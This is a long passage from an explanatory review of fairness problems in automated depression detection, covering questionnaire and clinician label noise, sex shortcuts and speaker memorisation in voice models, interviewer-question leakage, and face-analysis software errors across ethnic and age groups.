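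Physical illness can instead raise scores. An older man with heart failure might sleep badly and feel tired nearly every day (3 points each), and have a poor appetite and move slowly on more than half the days (2 points each). He would score 10 without any low mood or loss of interest, and a training set would label him as depressed. Not every illness has this effect, or at least not to the same degree. *Are the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 Suitable for Use in India?* reports that the PHQ-9 worked the same way for people with and without type 2 diabetes.

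Culture may affect which complaints people mention. Galenkamp and colleagues cite work suggesting that Chinese patients may report boredom, pain or fatigue rather than sadness. They also cite studies that found bodily complaints among depressed people worldwide, which weakens the old claim that only non-Western patients express distress this way. Cameron and colleagues describe research in which Japanese students reported fewer positive feelings than American students and so appeared more depressed, perhaps wrongly. This mainly affects questionnaires with positive statements such as "I enjoyed life", which the CES-D includes and the PHQ does not. *Psychometric Limitations of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression Scale* reports that, among American adults with HIV, white participants reported feeling "sad" or "depressed" more readily than equally depressed Black participants. Patel's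 much larger study found no comparable bias in the PHQ-9, so the finding may be specific to the CES-D or to that group of patients.

The effect of stigma is harder to isolate. In *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, a study of multiracial Americans, the item on thoughts of death or self-harm was strongly tied to depression in the youngest generation (a loading of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect link) but weakly in baby boomers (0.36). Older people may be less willing to admit to such thoughts, but the thoughts may also be more ordinary in old age and so a poorer sign of depression. The PHQ-8 avoids this problem by omitting the item.

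Translation can add errors, especially when the original question is confusing. The PHQ item on slowness or restlessness combines two opposite problems. People in an Amsterdam pilot found it so hard to answer that Galenkamp and colleagues split it in two, which they suggest may explain why they found no bias where an earlier Dutch study had. Their result on language was reassuring, but they couldn't test whether improvised translations changed the answers. Interviewers helped about a third of the Moroccan participants, often speaking Moroccan Arabic or Berber with them and filling in the form in Dutch, and the researchers had no detailed record of the language used.

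### The same score can need a different cut-off

Invariance concerns the score, but most training labels depend on a cut-off. Arias de la Torre and colleagues note that their study can't show where the cut-off should be, because that requires clinical interviews. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis in which a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity across studies with semi-structured interviews.

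The accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and its best cut-off score vary widely between studies. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, and the best cut-off in each study ranged from 3 to 18. Much of this variation is probably due to chance, since half the studies had 28 or fewer people with major depression. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* collected 27 tests of the questionnaire in sub-Saharan Africa and found sensitivities from 27% to 95%, with cut-offs from 4 to 15. The varying cut-offs and the mix of patients explain part of that range, but a cut-off of 10 may still not give equally accurate labels in Kampala and Chicago.

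Errors in the labels can also make a detector seem less accurate for one group when it isn't. Suppose the questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% for both sexes, and that 10% of women and 6% of men are depressed. Of 1,000 women, it labels 220 as depressed, and 85 of them are. Of 1,000 men, it labels 192, and 51 of them are. Measured against these labels, a detector that flagged every depressed person and nobody else would have a sensitivity of 39% for women (85 of 220) and 27% for men (51 of 192). A fairness study would report this as a 12-point gap.

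### How far clinicians agree on depression

A clinician's diagnosis may seem a safer label, but clinicians often disagree about major depression. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, it arranged trials in which two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing any previous diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports their agreement as kappa:

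κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The correction for chance matters because two clinicians who each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients at random would still agree on 58% of them, with both diagnosing depression in 9% and neither diagnosing it in 49%.

For major depression, kappa was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.35. The researchers call values from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". At the four sites with usable results, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. With a kappa of about 0.28, they would agree that 15 patients are depressed and that 55 are not. Each would also diagnose 15 patients whom the other does not, so the second clinician would confirm only half of the first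 clinician's diagnoses.

The trials used ordinary clinical interviews and did not exclude patients who had several disorders, which makes it harder for clinicians to agree. But the same approach produced a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, so depression seems to be a particular problem. A low kappa is evidence of noise but not necessarily of bias, because it doesn't show which patients clinicians misdiagnose.

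Kintsugi cited the same figure in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The slides attribute the 0.28 to the SCID-5, a semi-structured interview in which a clinician works through the DSM-5 criteria, but the field trials did not use that interview. The slides also put the lower bound for a model "perfect to the SCID-5" at 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. An unreliable reference does limit the accuracy that any model can appear to have, but *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a higher kappa for the SCID-5, 0.69 for depressive disorders. At that kappa, two interviewers who each diagnosed 30 of the 100 patients would agree on about 87 of them, compared with 70 in the example above.

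### Race and the diagnosis of schizophrenia

There is better evidence of bias in American diagnoses of schizophrenia. A meta-analysis described in *The weaponization of medicine* found that Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as white people to receive this diagnosis. One explanation is that clinicians give too much weight to hallucinations and delusions in Black patients and too little to depression, which can also cause psychotic symptoms. A system trained on the resulting records would learn from labels that wrongly mark some depressed Black patients as not depressed.

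*A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) tested this explanation at clinics in New Jersey that gave new patients the PHQ-9 whatever their diagnosis. The researchers used a cut-off of 15 because people with schizophrenia often lack motivation and pleasure and can score 10 without being depressed. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 African Americans (19%) scored 15 or more, compared with 2 of 80 white patients (3%). There was no significant difference among patients with schizoaffective disorder, a diagnosis that requires clinicians to consider mood.

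The result rests on ten people with high scores, and a high score is not a diagnosis. African Americans with schizophrenia might also be more likely to have depression, though the researchers knew of no evidence for this. But *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* found no significant difference in a survey of American doctors' office visits from 2010 to 2015, where 27.8% of Black patients and 25.0% of white patients with schizophrenia and related diagnoses were recorded as depressed. That survey depends on what doctors' offices record, so it would miss depression that a doctor had overlooked.

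Studies that hide the patient's race are more informative. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* describes earlier research on 79 patients who had mood disorders according to an expert consensus. Assessors who met the patients in person were more likely to diagnose schizophrenia and related disorders than experts who read transcripts of the same interviews with all clues to race removed. The assessors also recorded more of the main psychotic symptoms in African-American patients than in white patients, but the experts did not. Because the assessors and experts worked from the same interviews, differences in what the patients said can't explain the result.

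### How to find bias in a label

The most direct check is to interview people regardless of their questionnaire score. In the example that opened this section, 940 men have scores in the healthy range and 40 of them are depressed, so interviewers would find about one missed case for every 24 men and one for every 61 women in that range. Interviewing only people with high scores is cheaper but would find none of these cases.

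The type of interview matters too. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, distinguish semi-structured interviews, where a clinician can ask follow-up questions and use judgement, from fully structured ones, where the interviewer reads a script. A script may make answers more consistent but diagnoses less valid. Neither type necessarily removes prejudice. In the meta-analysis of schizophrenia diagnoses, structured methods did not significantly narrow the racial gap, although they may have had a small effect. A second expert could test the interviewer's judgement by assessing transcripts without knowing the patient's race or sex, but this would not show whether the patient held something back.

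To check whether a questionnaire understates men's depression, researchers need information from other people. A partner or relative may have noticed irritability, drinking or withdrawal that a man didn't mention, although relatives have their own ideas about how a depressed man or woman behaves. Researchers can also look at later outcomes. If men were more likely than women with the same score to have a depressive episode or attempt suicide over the following year, the questionnaire might be understating men's depression. Treatment records are weaker evidence, because people who avoid admitting to low mood may also avoid doctors.

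Kintsugi says it compared its model with SCID-5 interviews for its FDA application. But the published study that found a 15-point gap in sensitivity between women and men used only PHQ-9 labels. If the PHQ-9 misses depressed men who play down their symptoms, and the voice model misses them too, the true gap is wider.

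## Why do voice systems make different errors for women and men?

Even with perfect labels, a voice model can learn to flag one sex as depressed more readily than the other. This can happen when depression is more common among women in the training data, because a voice usually reveals the speaker's sex. In the training part of DAIC-WOZ, 17 of 44 women (39%) and 14 of 63 men (22%) are labelled as depressed. A model that gives higher depression scores to higher-pitched voices will therefore match the labels better, even if pitch is unrelated to mood. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the illness.

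### How a female voice becomes evidence of depression

Training adjusts a model's weights until its scores fit the labels, and the model tends to rely on the signals that are easiest to detect. Sex is very easy to detect from pitch. In the voice studies described earlier, average pitch differed by more than 80 Hz between healthy women and men but by less than 2 Hz between depressed people and comparison groups.

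In the training set, the odds of depression are 17 to 27 for women and 14 to 49 for men, so they are 2.2 times as high for women. A logistic regression with the speaker's sex as its only input would add the logarithm of that ratio, 0.79, to z for every woman. The invented woman at the laptop had a z of 0.7 and a score of 0.67. If the model that scored her subtracted 0.79 for a male voice, a man who paused, spoke and smiled exactly as she did would have a z of −0.09 and a score of 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag her but not him.

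A common training step makes sex a more useful shortcut for predicting depression. In the full training set, a yes-or-no rule based on sex is no better than labelling everyone healthy, which is correct for 76 of the 107 people, because most of the women are not depressed either. To keep programs from labelling everyone healthy, engineers often discard non-depressed recordings until both labels are equally common. Randomly cutting the 76 non-depressed people to 31 leaves about 11 women and 20 men. Now 17 of 28 women are depressed but only 14 of 34 men, and a program that labelled every woman depressed and every man healthy would be correct for 37 of 62 people, or 60%, without using any information about mood.

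### The first test of the shortcut

Bailey and Plumbley first demonstrated the problem in 2020. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network that had done well in the 2016 competition, and trained two versions. The first used the DAIC-WOZ training set with only the labels balanced. For the second, they sorted the recordings into four groups (depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men) and cut each group to 14 recordings, the size of the smallest, so that sex was unrelated to depression in the training data.

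They measured performance with the F1 score, which for depression is:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases)

The score is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that finds none of the depressed people. The same formula gives a score for the non-depressed label, and the overall figure is the average of the two. Bailey and Plumbley tested both versions on the 35 validation interviews. They also tested networks that take in the raw sound wave, because a spectrogram might emphasise pitch and so make sex easier to detect. Each network had two training schedules.

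| Network | Overall F1, before → after balancing | Depressed women | Depressed men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, schedule 1 | .627 → .539 | .619 → .397 | .279 → .264 |
| Spectrogram, schedule 2 | .634 → .549 | .641 → .449 | .277 → .324 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer, schedule 1 | .604 → .609 | .537 → .470 | .417 → .502 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer, schedule 2 | .619 → .641 | .547 → .418 | .471 → .555 |
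| Raw audio, two filter layers, schedule 1 | .648 → .617 | .582 → .419 | .387 → .507 |
| Raw audio, two filter layers, schedule 2 | .658 → .630 | .615 → .462 | .267 → .598 |

Because the spectrogram network's score fell by about 14%, Bailey and Plumbley conclude that the original data had inflated its performance and that raw audio may be more robust. The overall scores are weak evidence for this, because sex barely predicts depression in the validation set, where 7 of 19 women (37%) and 5 of 16 men (31%) are depressed. Labelling all women as depressed and all men as healthy would be right for about 18 of the 35 people, so if the network had stopped using sex as a shortcut, its score on this set should have barely fallen.

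Something else probably lowered the score. One possibility is the loss of training data, since the balanced set kept only 56 of 107 recordings. The real loss was smaller, because DepAudioNet already discarded non-depressed speech to balance the labels, but it included three of the 17 depressed women. Chance could also explain the fall from .627 to .539, since classifying just three of the 35 people differently is enough to produce it.

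The columns for depressed women and men are more persuasive. The score for depressed women fell in all six comparisons, and the score for depressed men rose in five. We would expect this pattern if the networks had learned to associate female voices with depression and male voices with health, and that association had then weakened. However, all six comparisons use the same 12 depressed people, five of them men.

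### A test set where sex is no help

The test part of DAIC-WOZ is better suited to detecting the shortcut because depression is about equally common among its women and men, so a model should flag both at about the same rate. Hu and colleagues trained two networks on the other interviews, in which depression is more common among women. Before any correction, one network flagged women 2.6 times as often as men, and the other 1.9 times as often.

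The two networks' published scores let us work out whom each one flagged. The first correctly flagged five of the seven depressed women and two of the seven depressed men, and wrongly flagged six of 17 healthy women and two of 16 healthy men. The second correctly flagged six of the seven depressed women and four of the seven depressed men, and wrongly flagged four of the 17 healthy women and one of the 16 healthy men. Both networks missed more depressed men and wrongly flagged more healthy women, as did the model in Kintsugi's much larger study.

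However, Hu and colleagues gave their networks the speaker's sex as an extra input. Their result is good evidence that a network will use the link between sex and depression in DAIC-WOZ, but it doesn't show that a network would have inferred the speaker's sex from sound alone.

### The same features carry sex and depression

In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) ranked the standard set of 88 acoustic features from the 107 training interviews by how strongly they were related to depression. Of the top 20, 11 also differed significantly between women and men. The five most strongly related to depression were four measures of pitch (the average and three percentiles) and the bandwidth of the third formant, one of the resonances of the vocal tract. All five were also among the 20 features that best distinguished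 the sexes.

Pitch could top a ranking of voice measures by their correlation with depression scores even if depression had no effect on pitch. Women in the sample averaged 7.43 on the PHQ-8 and men 5.59, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.17 between sex and score. If pitch has a correlation of 0.85 with sex, the sex difference in scores alone would give pitch a correlation of about 0.14 with the PHQ-8. In the larger dataset that Sha and colleagues examined, the strongest correlation for any voice measure was −0.08. A ranking that does not adjust for sex can therefore place a marker of sex above real but weak signs of depression.

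*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a later study of all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, supports this reading. It measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length for each word and summarised them for each speaker. The summaries were very stable, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.996 between alternate parts of an interview. None correlated with PHQ-8 depression scores more strongly than 0.044 in either direction. The results rule out correlations of 0.16 or more but not weaker ones. These four measures seem to reflect who is speaking far more than how depressed the person is, although other features, such as the delay before an answer, may track depression better.

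A feature can differ between women and men and still distinguish depressed from healthy people within each sex, so an overlap between the two lists does not prove bias. Ranking the features separately for each sex would show whether they do this. It would also remove the shortcut, but leave even fewer depressed people to learn from.

### Why studies disagree about which sex is worse off

Published studies don't all find more missed cases among men and more false alarms among women, the pattern we would expect if the shortcut were the only cause. Their results vary partly because they use different measures.

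In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three large speech models on E-DAIC and tested them on clips of about ten seconds. Before any correction, all three had a higher F1 for depressed women than for depressed men, and the researchers concluded that the models detected depression better in women. But 74% of the women's test clips came from depressed speakers, against 19% of the men's, and F1 rises with that share. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% for both sexes would have an F1 for depression of .69 on these women and .36 on these men. The published scores and clip counts are enough to calculate the actual error rates.

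| Model | F1 for depression, women / men | Sensitivity, women / men | Specificity, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | .62 / .22 | 50% / 25% | 66% / 77% |
| HuBERT | .47 / .32 | 35% / 43% | 60% / 70% |
| WavLM | .36 / .27 | 23% / 28% | 79% / 82% |

Only wav2vec2 was more likely to recognise depression in women than in men. HuBERT and WavLM had lower sensitivity and lower specificity for women, so women were worse off by the standard of equal opportunity. For post-traumatic stress disorder, Kim and colleagues found a lower F1 for women in all three models, with the largest gap in WavLM (.11 for women against .50 for men). The base rates may distort that comparison too, but they are hard to check because the paper's counts of clips from people with the disorder don't add up.

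A similar problem affects *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, which reports one of the better recent results for a simple model on DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. Its best system uses 15 acoustic features and was 82% accurate on 54 people who were not in its training data. The researchers compare the sexes using a normalised cost, which here is the system's error rate divided by the error rate of a program that gives everyone in the group the more common label. A value of 1 means the system does no better than that program. The best system scored 0.64 for the 24 women and 0.40 for the 30 men.

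The published costs imply that 10 of the 24 women and 8 of the 30 men were depressed. The system was therefore right about roughly 73% of women and 89% of men. This gap is wider than the costs suggest because they are measured relative to a program that labels everyone as not depressed, and that program makes more mistakes about women, so the standard for women is easier to meet. With a different method for choosing the 15 features, the cost was 0.93 for women and 1.05 for men, which makes men appear worse off. Yet the same costs imply an accuracy of about 61% for women and 72% for men. The same predictions can favour either sex, depending on whether we use cost or accuracy. Even for the best system, the gap is only about six mistakes among 24 women against three among 30 men.

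The people in the training data matter as well. Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, trained seven kinds of model on voice messages from 67 women and 19 men in Brazil. They tested the models on 74 other people, whom psychiatrists had interviewed, so the labels do not depend on a questionnaire like the PHQ-9. When people described their past week, the best model correctly classified 91.7% of women and 75% of men. Unlike Kintsugi's model, it had both lower sensitivity for men (75%, compared with 93% for women) and lower specificity (75%, compared with 90%). A different threshold for men could not have closed this gap, because the model was worse at telling depressed men from healthy ones.

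The simplest explanation is that the models were trained on only eight depressed men. Otani and colleagues also suggest that norms of masculinity lead men to express less emotion, which would leave fewer cues in the voice. Consistent with this, the gap almost disappeared when people counted from one to ten. The best accuracy on that task was about 84% for women and 80% for men, and three of the seven models did better for men. But counting has almost no emotional content, so the men's improvement is odd if the models detect depression through emotional expression. The groups are also small. The 17-point gap in the first task amounts to six people, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The researchers picked the best of seven models separately for each sex and task after seeing the test results, so all four best accuracies are probably too high.

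A shortage of men can't fully explain the difference in errors. Men outnumber women in the DAIC-WOZ training set by 63 to 44, yet the networks of Hu and colleagues still missed most or nearly half of the depressed men in the test. The problem in that training set is that so few of the men are depressed. Adding healthy men to a training set with too few men would make it look more balanced by sex but strengthen the association between a male voice and health.

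Even when the scores stay the same, the threshold affects whether the larger gap between women and men is in missed cases or false alarms. Suppose that depressed people score 1.1 standard deviations higher than healthy people of the same sex, and that women score half a standard deviation higher than men at the same level of health. With a strict threshold, the system might find 34% of depressed women and 18% of depressed men, with false alarms for 7% of healthy women and 2% of healthy men. The main problem is that it misses depressed men. With a lenient threshold, it might find 95% of depressed women and 86% of depressed men but raise false alarms for 69% of healthy women and 50% of healthy men. The larger gap is then in false alarms, which puts women at the greater disadvantage.

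Some reversals are probably noise. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the average of sensitivity and specificity was higher for men when the model used the 20 or 60 features most related to depression, and higher for women when it used 30 or all 88. With all 88, the averages were close to chance, at 53% for women and 50% for men, and the model flagged only one woman and one man, so there is little point in asking which sex it serves better. Their separate study of anxiety during public speaking, with 14 women and 16 men, found somewhat larger errors for women.

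Research on other illnesses is also inconclusive. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) cites a survey in which some studies found better performance for men and others for women, and notes that most studies don't report results by sex.

### Recognising the speaker

A comparison between the sexes also depends on whether the system detects depression at all. Sha and colleagues found that in many published studies, a model could recognise test speakers from its training data instead of detecting depression. A more recent experiment measures how much this can inflate accuracy.

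Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, cut the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 clips and set aside 714 clips from 38 people as a test. They made two training sets of 5,117 clips each. One had no clips from the test speakers, and the other included 714 clips from them that were not in the test. Because the training sets were the same size and the test was identical, any difference in results had to come from training on the test speakers' voices.

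One network, a version of wav2vec 2.0, detected depression with 97.65% accuracy in familiar speakers and 58.74% in new ones. Another network in the study scored 54.76% in both conditions, apparently by labelling every clip as depressed, so with new speakers wav2vec 2.0 was only four points better than a program that ignores the voice. With familiar speakers, wav2vec 2.0's internal features also identified which of the 38 people was talking 91% of the time, compared with less than 3% for guessing. Networks whose features barely identified the speakers never exceeded 67% accuracy on depression.

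This kind of memorising can hide a gap between the sexes. A network that identifies each speaker and reproduces their label from training will be right about nearly all women and nearly all men, so a fairness audit would find equal error rates. The gap would appear only when the system was used on new patients. A fairness result is therefore not much use if the study had the same speakers in its training and test data.

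### When the interviewer gives the answer away

Systems that use the transcript have another shortcut, because the interviewer's questions depend on what the person has already said. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained the same type of model once on only the participants' answers and once on only the questions from Ellie, the animated interviewer. The model trained on answers had an F1 of .85 on the validation interviews, and the one trained on questions had an F1 of .88.

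The questions worked so well because a human was choosing them. If a participant said yes when Ellie asked about a past diagnosis of depression, the controller usually had her ask how long ago it was, whether the person still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. The model had learned to detect these follow-up questions, most of which come in the second half of the interview. Burdisso and colleagues confirmed this with a second type of model, which had an F1 of .84 using questions from the second half and .60 using those from the first.

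In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in E-DAIC and in a set of Italian interviews with clinical diagnoses. For the Italian interviews, a model given only the questions had an F1 of .98, against .79 for one given only the answers. Results on the held-out test interviews were less consistent. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, one type of model did much worse with the questions than with the answers (.53 against .68), while another did slightly better (.62 against .59). The shortcut may not help a model that uses only sound, since most systems in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* did better with the participant's voice than with Ellie's.

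Questions about therapy could also produce a gap between women and men. They reveal who has already been diagnosed or treated, and Otani and colleagues cite research linking traditional masculine norms to less help-seeking. If depressed men in the interviews were less likely to have seen a therapist, a model that relied on these questions would miss more of them, including men who had never sought help and for whom screening would be most useful.

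### Transgender and non-binary speakers

The comparisons above sort everyone into women and men. Otani and colleagues list the lack of transgender participants as a limitation of their study, and the breakdowns of DAIC-WOZ have no category for non-binary people. Even a large study might include too few transgender and non-binary people to measure error rates for them reliably. If they made up 1% of the 4,456 people in Kintsugi's validation set, there would be about 45 of them, and about 20 of those would be depressed.

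A model that has learned to associate a high voice with depression responds to pitch, whatever the speaker's sex or gender. Testosterone treatment usually deepens the voice, so a transgender man's depression score could fall in the first months of treatment even if his mood stayed the same. A clinic using the score to follow his progress might mistake the drop for recovery.

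## Do faces show depression in the same way across groups?

A video of a face usually reveals a person's sex, rough age and skin colour, so a face-based system can learn shortcuts just as a voice-based one can. Its errors can also be unequal because depression may change some people's faces less than others', or in a different way. The software that measures the face may also be less accurate for some groups, so a person's score can be wrong even if their expression is typical of depression.

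### What depression does to a face

The most common finding is that depressed people smile less. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, which summarises earlier reviews, also lists weaker and less varied expressions, more frowning, less eye contact and a lowered gaze. Software measures smiles and frowns as action units and also tracks gaze direction and head position. In *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning*, which recorded people with camera glasses, patients with major depression smiled less and looked neutral more often.

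Other signs are less consistent. The summary of reviews reports more lip pressing in depression, but Miyayama, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*, cite a study that found less of it. *Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response* reviewed whether patients' faces change as they recover. The only facial change that repeatedly accompanied improvement in depression was more smiling or mouth movement, seen in 4 of 18 studies.

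Facial expression also varies among depressed people. In *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony*, depressed patients watched a film clip of a stand-up comedian. Those with melancholic depression, a form marked by a loss of pleasure, showed less activity than the other patients in six action units involved in smiling. A detector that relies on reduced smiling would probably identify melancholic patients more easily than other depressed patients. If melancholic depression were more common in one group, the detector's sensitivity would differ between groups even if it measured every face perfectly.

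### How closely faces follow feelings

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known criticism of reading feelings from faces. It reviews research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and finds that people smile when happy and frown when sad more often than by chance. But people express the same emotion with different facial movements, and the same movement can accompany different emotions or none. Researchers have also documented too little about how culture and context affect expressions. The European Union cites much the same problems in its ban on emotion recognition at work.

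Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when concentrating, so a scowl is weak evidence of anger.

Psychologists disagree about how weak the link is between emotions and facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of whether emotions occur with their expected expressions and concluded that they had no meaningful association. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same results show a substantial association, about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors' expressions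 varied widely when they posed emotions for detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Emotions and expressions may well be linked on average, but such a loose link is a poor basis for judging what one person feels.

Later evidence suggests that cultures differ more in how strongly people express feelings than in which facial movements they use. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt. Many movements differed in intensity in Japan but accompanied similar experiences. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that people in six countries matched certain expressions to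 the same 12 concepts, including sadness and tiredness. Because that study tested how people interpret faces, it does not show that people make a sad face whenever they are sad.

Sadness may be especially hard to measure from faces. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, women and men who reported more joy while watching videos also had expressions that software rated as more positive. For sadness, there was no significant correlation in either sex. This may be why studies of depression find missing smiles more often than sad faces.

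A depression detector needs only a statistical link between facial movements and the depression label, so the criticism by Barrett and colleagues about identifying emotions applies less directly to a model that learns this link from data. Some systems, however, assign fixed meanings to facial movements. *A dual-stream temporal attention LSTM with visual feature enhancement for depression screening*, which describes a system for screening prisoners, lists a lowered brow as a sign of depression and raised lip corners as a sign of happiness. Even a model without such a list can be unfair. If it links less smiling with depression and people in one culture smile less, a single threshold would flag more healthy people from that culture. Such cultural differences are one reason Cameron and colleagues compared American and Chinese data.

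### From a misplaced landmark to a higher score

OpenFace, which many of these studies use, first finds the face and places landmarks on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyebrows. It then estimates head position, gaze direction and action units. Miyayama and colleagues explain that it estimates the action units separately for each frame, from the appearance of the skin and the shape that the landmarks form. If it misplaces the corners of the mouth, it can therefore mismeasure the smile, and the depression model cannot detect the error.

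The invented woman at the laptop smiled half a standard deviation less than average. With the weights given earlier, her score was 0.67, below a threshold of 0.7. If the software underestimated her smile by one standard deviation, z would rise from 0.7 to 1.3 and her score to 0.79, so the system would flag her. Making the same error for everyone in her group would have the same effect as lowering the threshold for that group, and the system would wrongly flag more of its healthy members.

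Such software is likely to make errors of this kind with older people because of the faces used to develop it. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* reports an average agreement of 0.73 (1 is perfect) between OpenFace and human coders on a dataset called DISFA. According to *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), DISFA has only 27 participants, and most other collections with coded action units consist mainly of young, healthy people. One covers ages 18 to 29, and even its extended version stops at 66. Wrinkles and less elastic skin change how a movement looks on an older face.

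Taati and colleagues measured how often another program, the commercial FaceReader, failed to find a face, in which case it returns no action units. They used an image generator to make 10,710 portraits, roughly balanced by sex, age and five ethnic groups. Half were neutral, and the rest showed pain or another expression, such as talking or laughing.

| Faces FaceReader failed to find, % | All images | Pain | Talking, laughing etc. | Neutral |
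|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4 | 29.9 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| South Asian | 6.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| White | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FaceReader also failed on 6.8% of older faces but only 1.2% of young ones, and on 6.6% of men but 2.0% of women. It failed most often on Black men, at 18.8%. Taati and colleagues attribute the ethnic gap to skin tone. However, they varied nationality rather than skin tone alone in the image generator's prompts, so other facial features may have contributed. The rates could also differ for real faces.

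The effect these failures would have on a depression score depends on how the system handles missing frames. Suppose a Black patient smiles in 20% of the frames of a video, and the software loses 6.6% of the smiling frames and 3.7% of the neutral ones. If the system ignores missing frames, smiles make up 19.5% of the rest, almost the same share as before. If it counts missing frames as frames without movement, the patient's measured smiling falls by 6.6%, compared with 0.2% for a white patient. Both effects are small compared with the differences for faces in pain. The larger risk may be that the software finds a face but measures it badly, because the system then receives a wrong measurement rather than a missing one.

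A gap in finding faces does not always come with a gap in interpreting them. Taati and colleagues also tested a published pain detector on the generated faces. It scored a random face in pain higher than a random face without pain about equally often for Black faces (70%) and white faces (69%), where chance is 50%. It did so less often for men than for women (67% against 75%) and for older than for younger people (66% against 73%). The generator may have shown pain more clearly on some faces than on others, which would produce such gaps even with a fair detector.

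### Face, voice, language and pulse compared

Few studies have examined the fairness of detecting depression from faces alone. *Context Matters* (2026) identifies only one earlier study, which tried to stop a model from relying on gender. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of different signals in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*. They recorded video interviews with 73 native English speakers aged 18 to 65. Of these, 51 had a mental health condition or had been diagnosed with one in the past year, and 22 were controls. A psychiatrist and clinical team confirmed the diagnoses. The main task was to tell these two groups apart, so the fairness results concern mental illness in general, not only depression.

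Jiang and colleagues trained separate models on four kinds of signal: face, voice, language and heart rate. Software estimated seven emotions and 12 action units from the face and measured acoustic features of the voice. The researchers analysed a transcript of the speech using sentiment analysis and a large language model. Software can estimate heart rate from slight changes in facial colour as blood flows through the skin. The researchers also combined the models' predictions by voting.

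They measured fairness by race, gender, age and education with two ratios, each of which is 1 when groups are treated equally. The demographic parity ratio is a form of disparate impact, with the lowest share flagged divided by the highest. The equalised odds ratio compares error rates:

equalised odds ratio = the smaller of (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity) and (lowest false-alarm rate / highest false-alarm rate)

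No signal was consistently the fairest. A model that ranked well for one characteristic could rank badly for another, and the most accurate models, including those using the heart rate and the vote, were no fairer than the rest. Both ratios were lowest for race. Across all the models, performance was better for white people than for Black or Asian people, for men than for women, and for people aged 40 or over than for younger people. People with less education had better results overall, but worse results when the model used the sentiment of their language. The language-model features were reasonably fair except by race.

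Younger people outnumbered older ones in the training data but did not get better results, so having more data from a group did not guarantee better results for it. Video quality doesn't explain the differences either, because it was not significantly related to any of the four characteristics. Skin tone could affect the heart-rate estimate, which depends on facial colour, but Jiang and colleagues say this needs more research. In earlier work, they found no significant difference between skin tones in how accurately software recognised emotions in 3,446 facial images.

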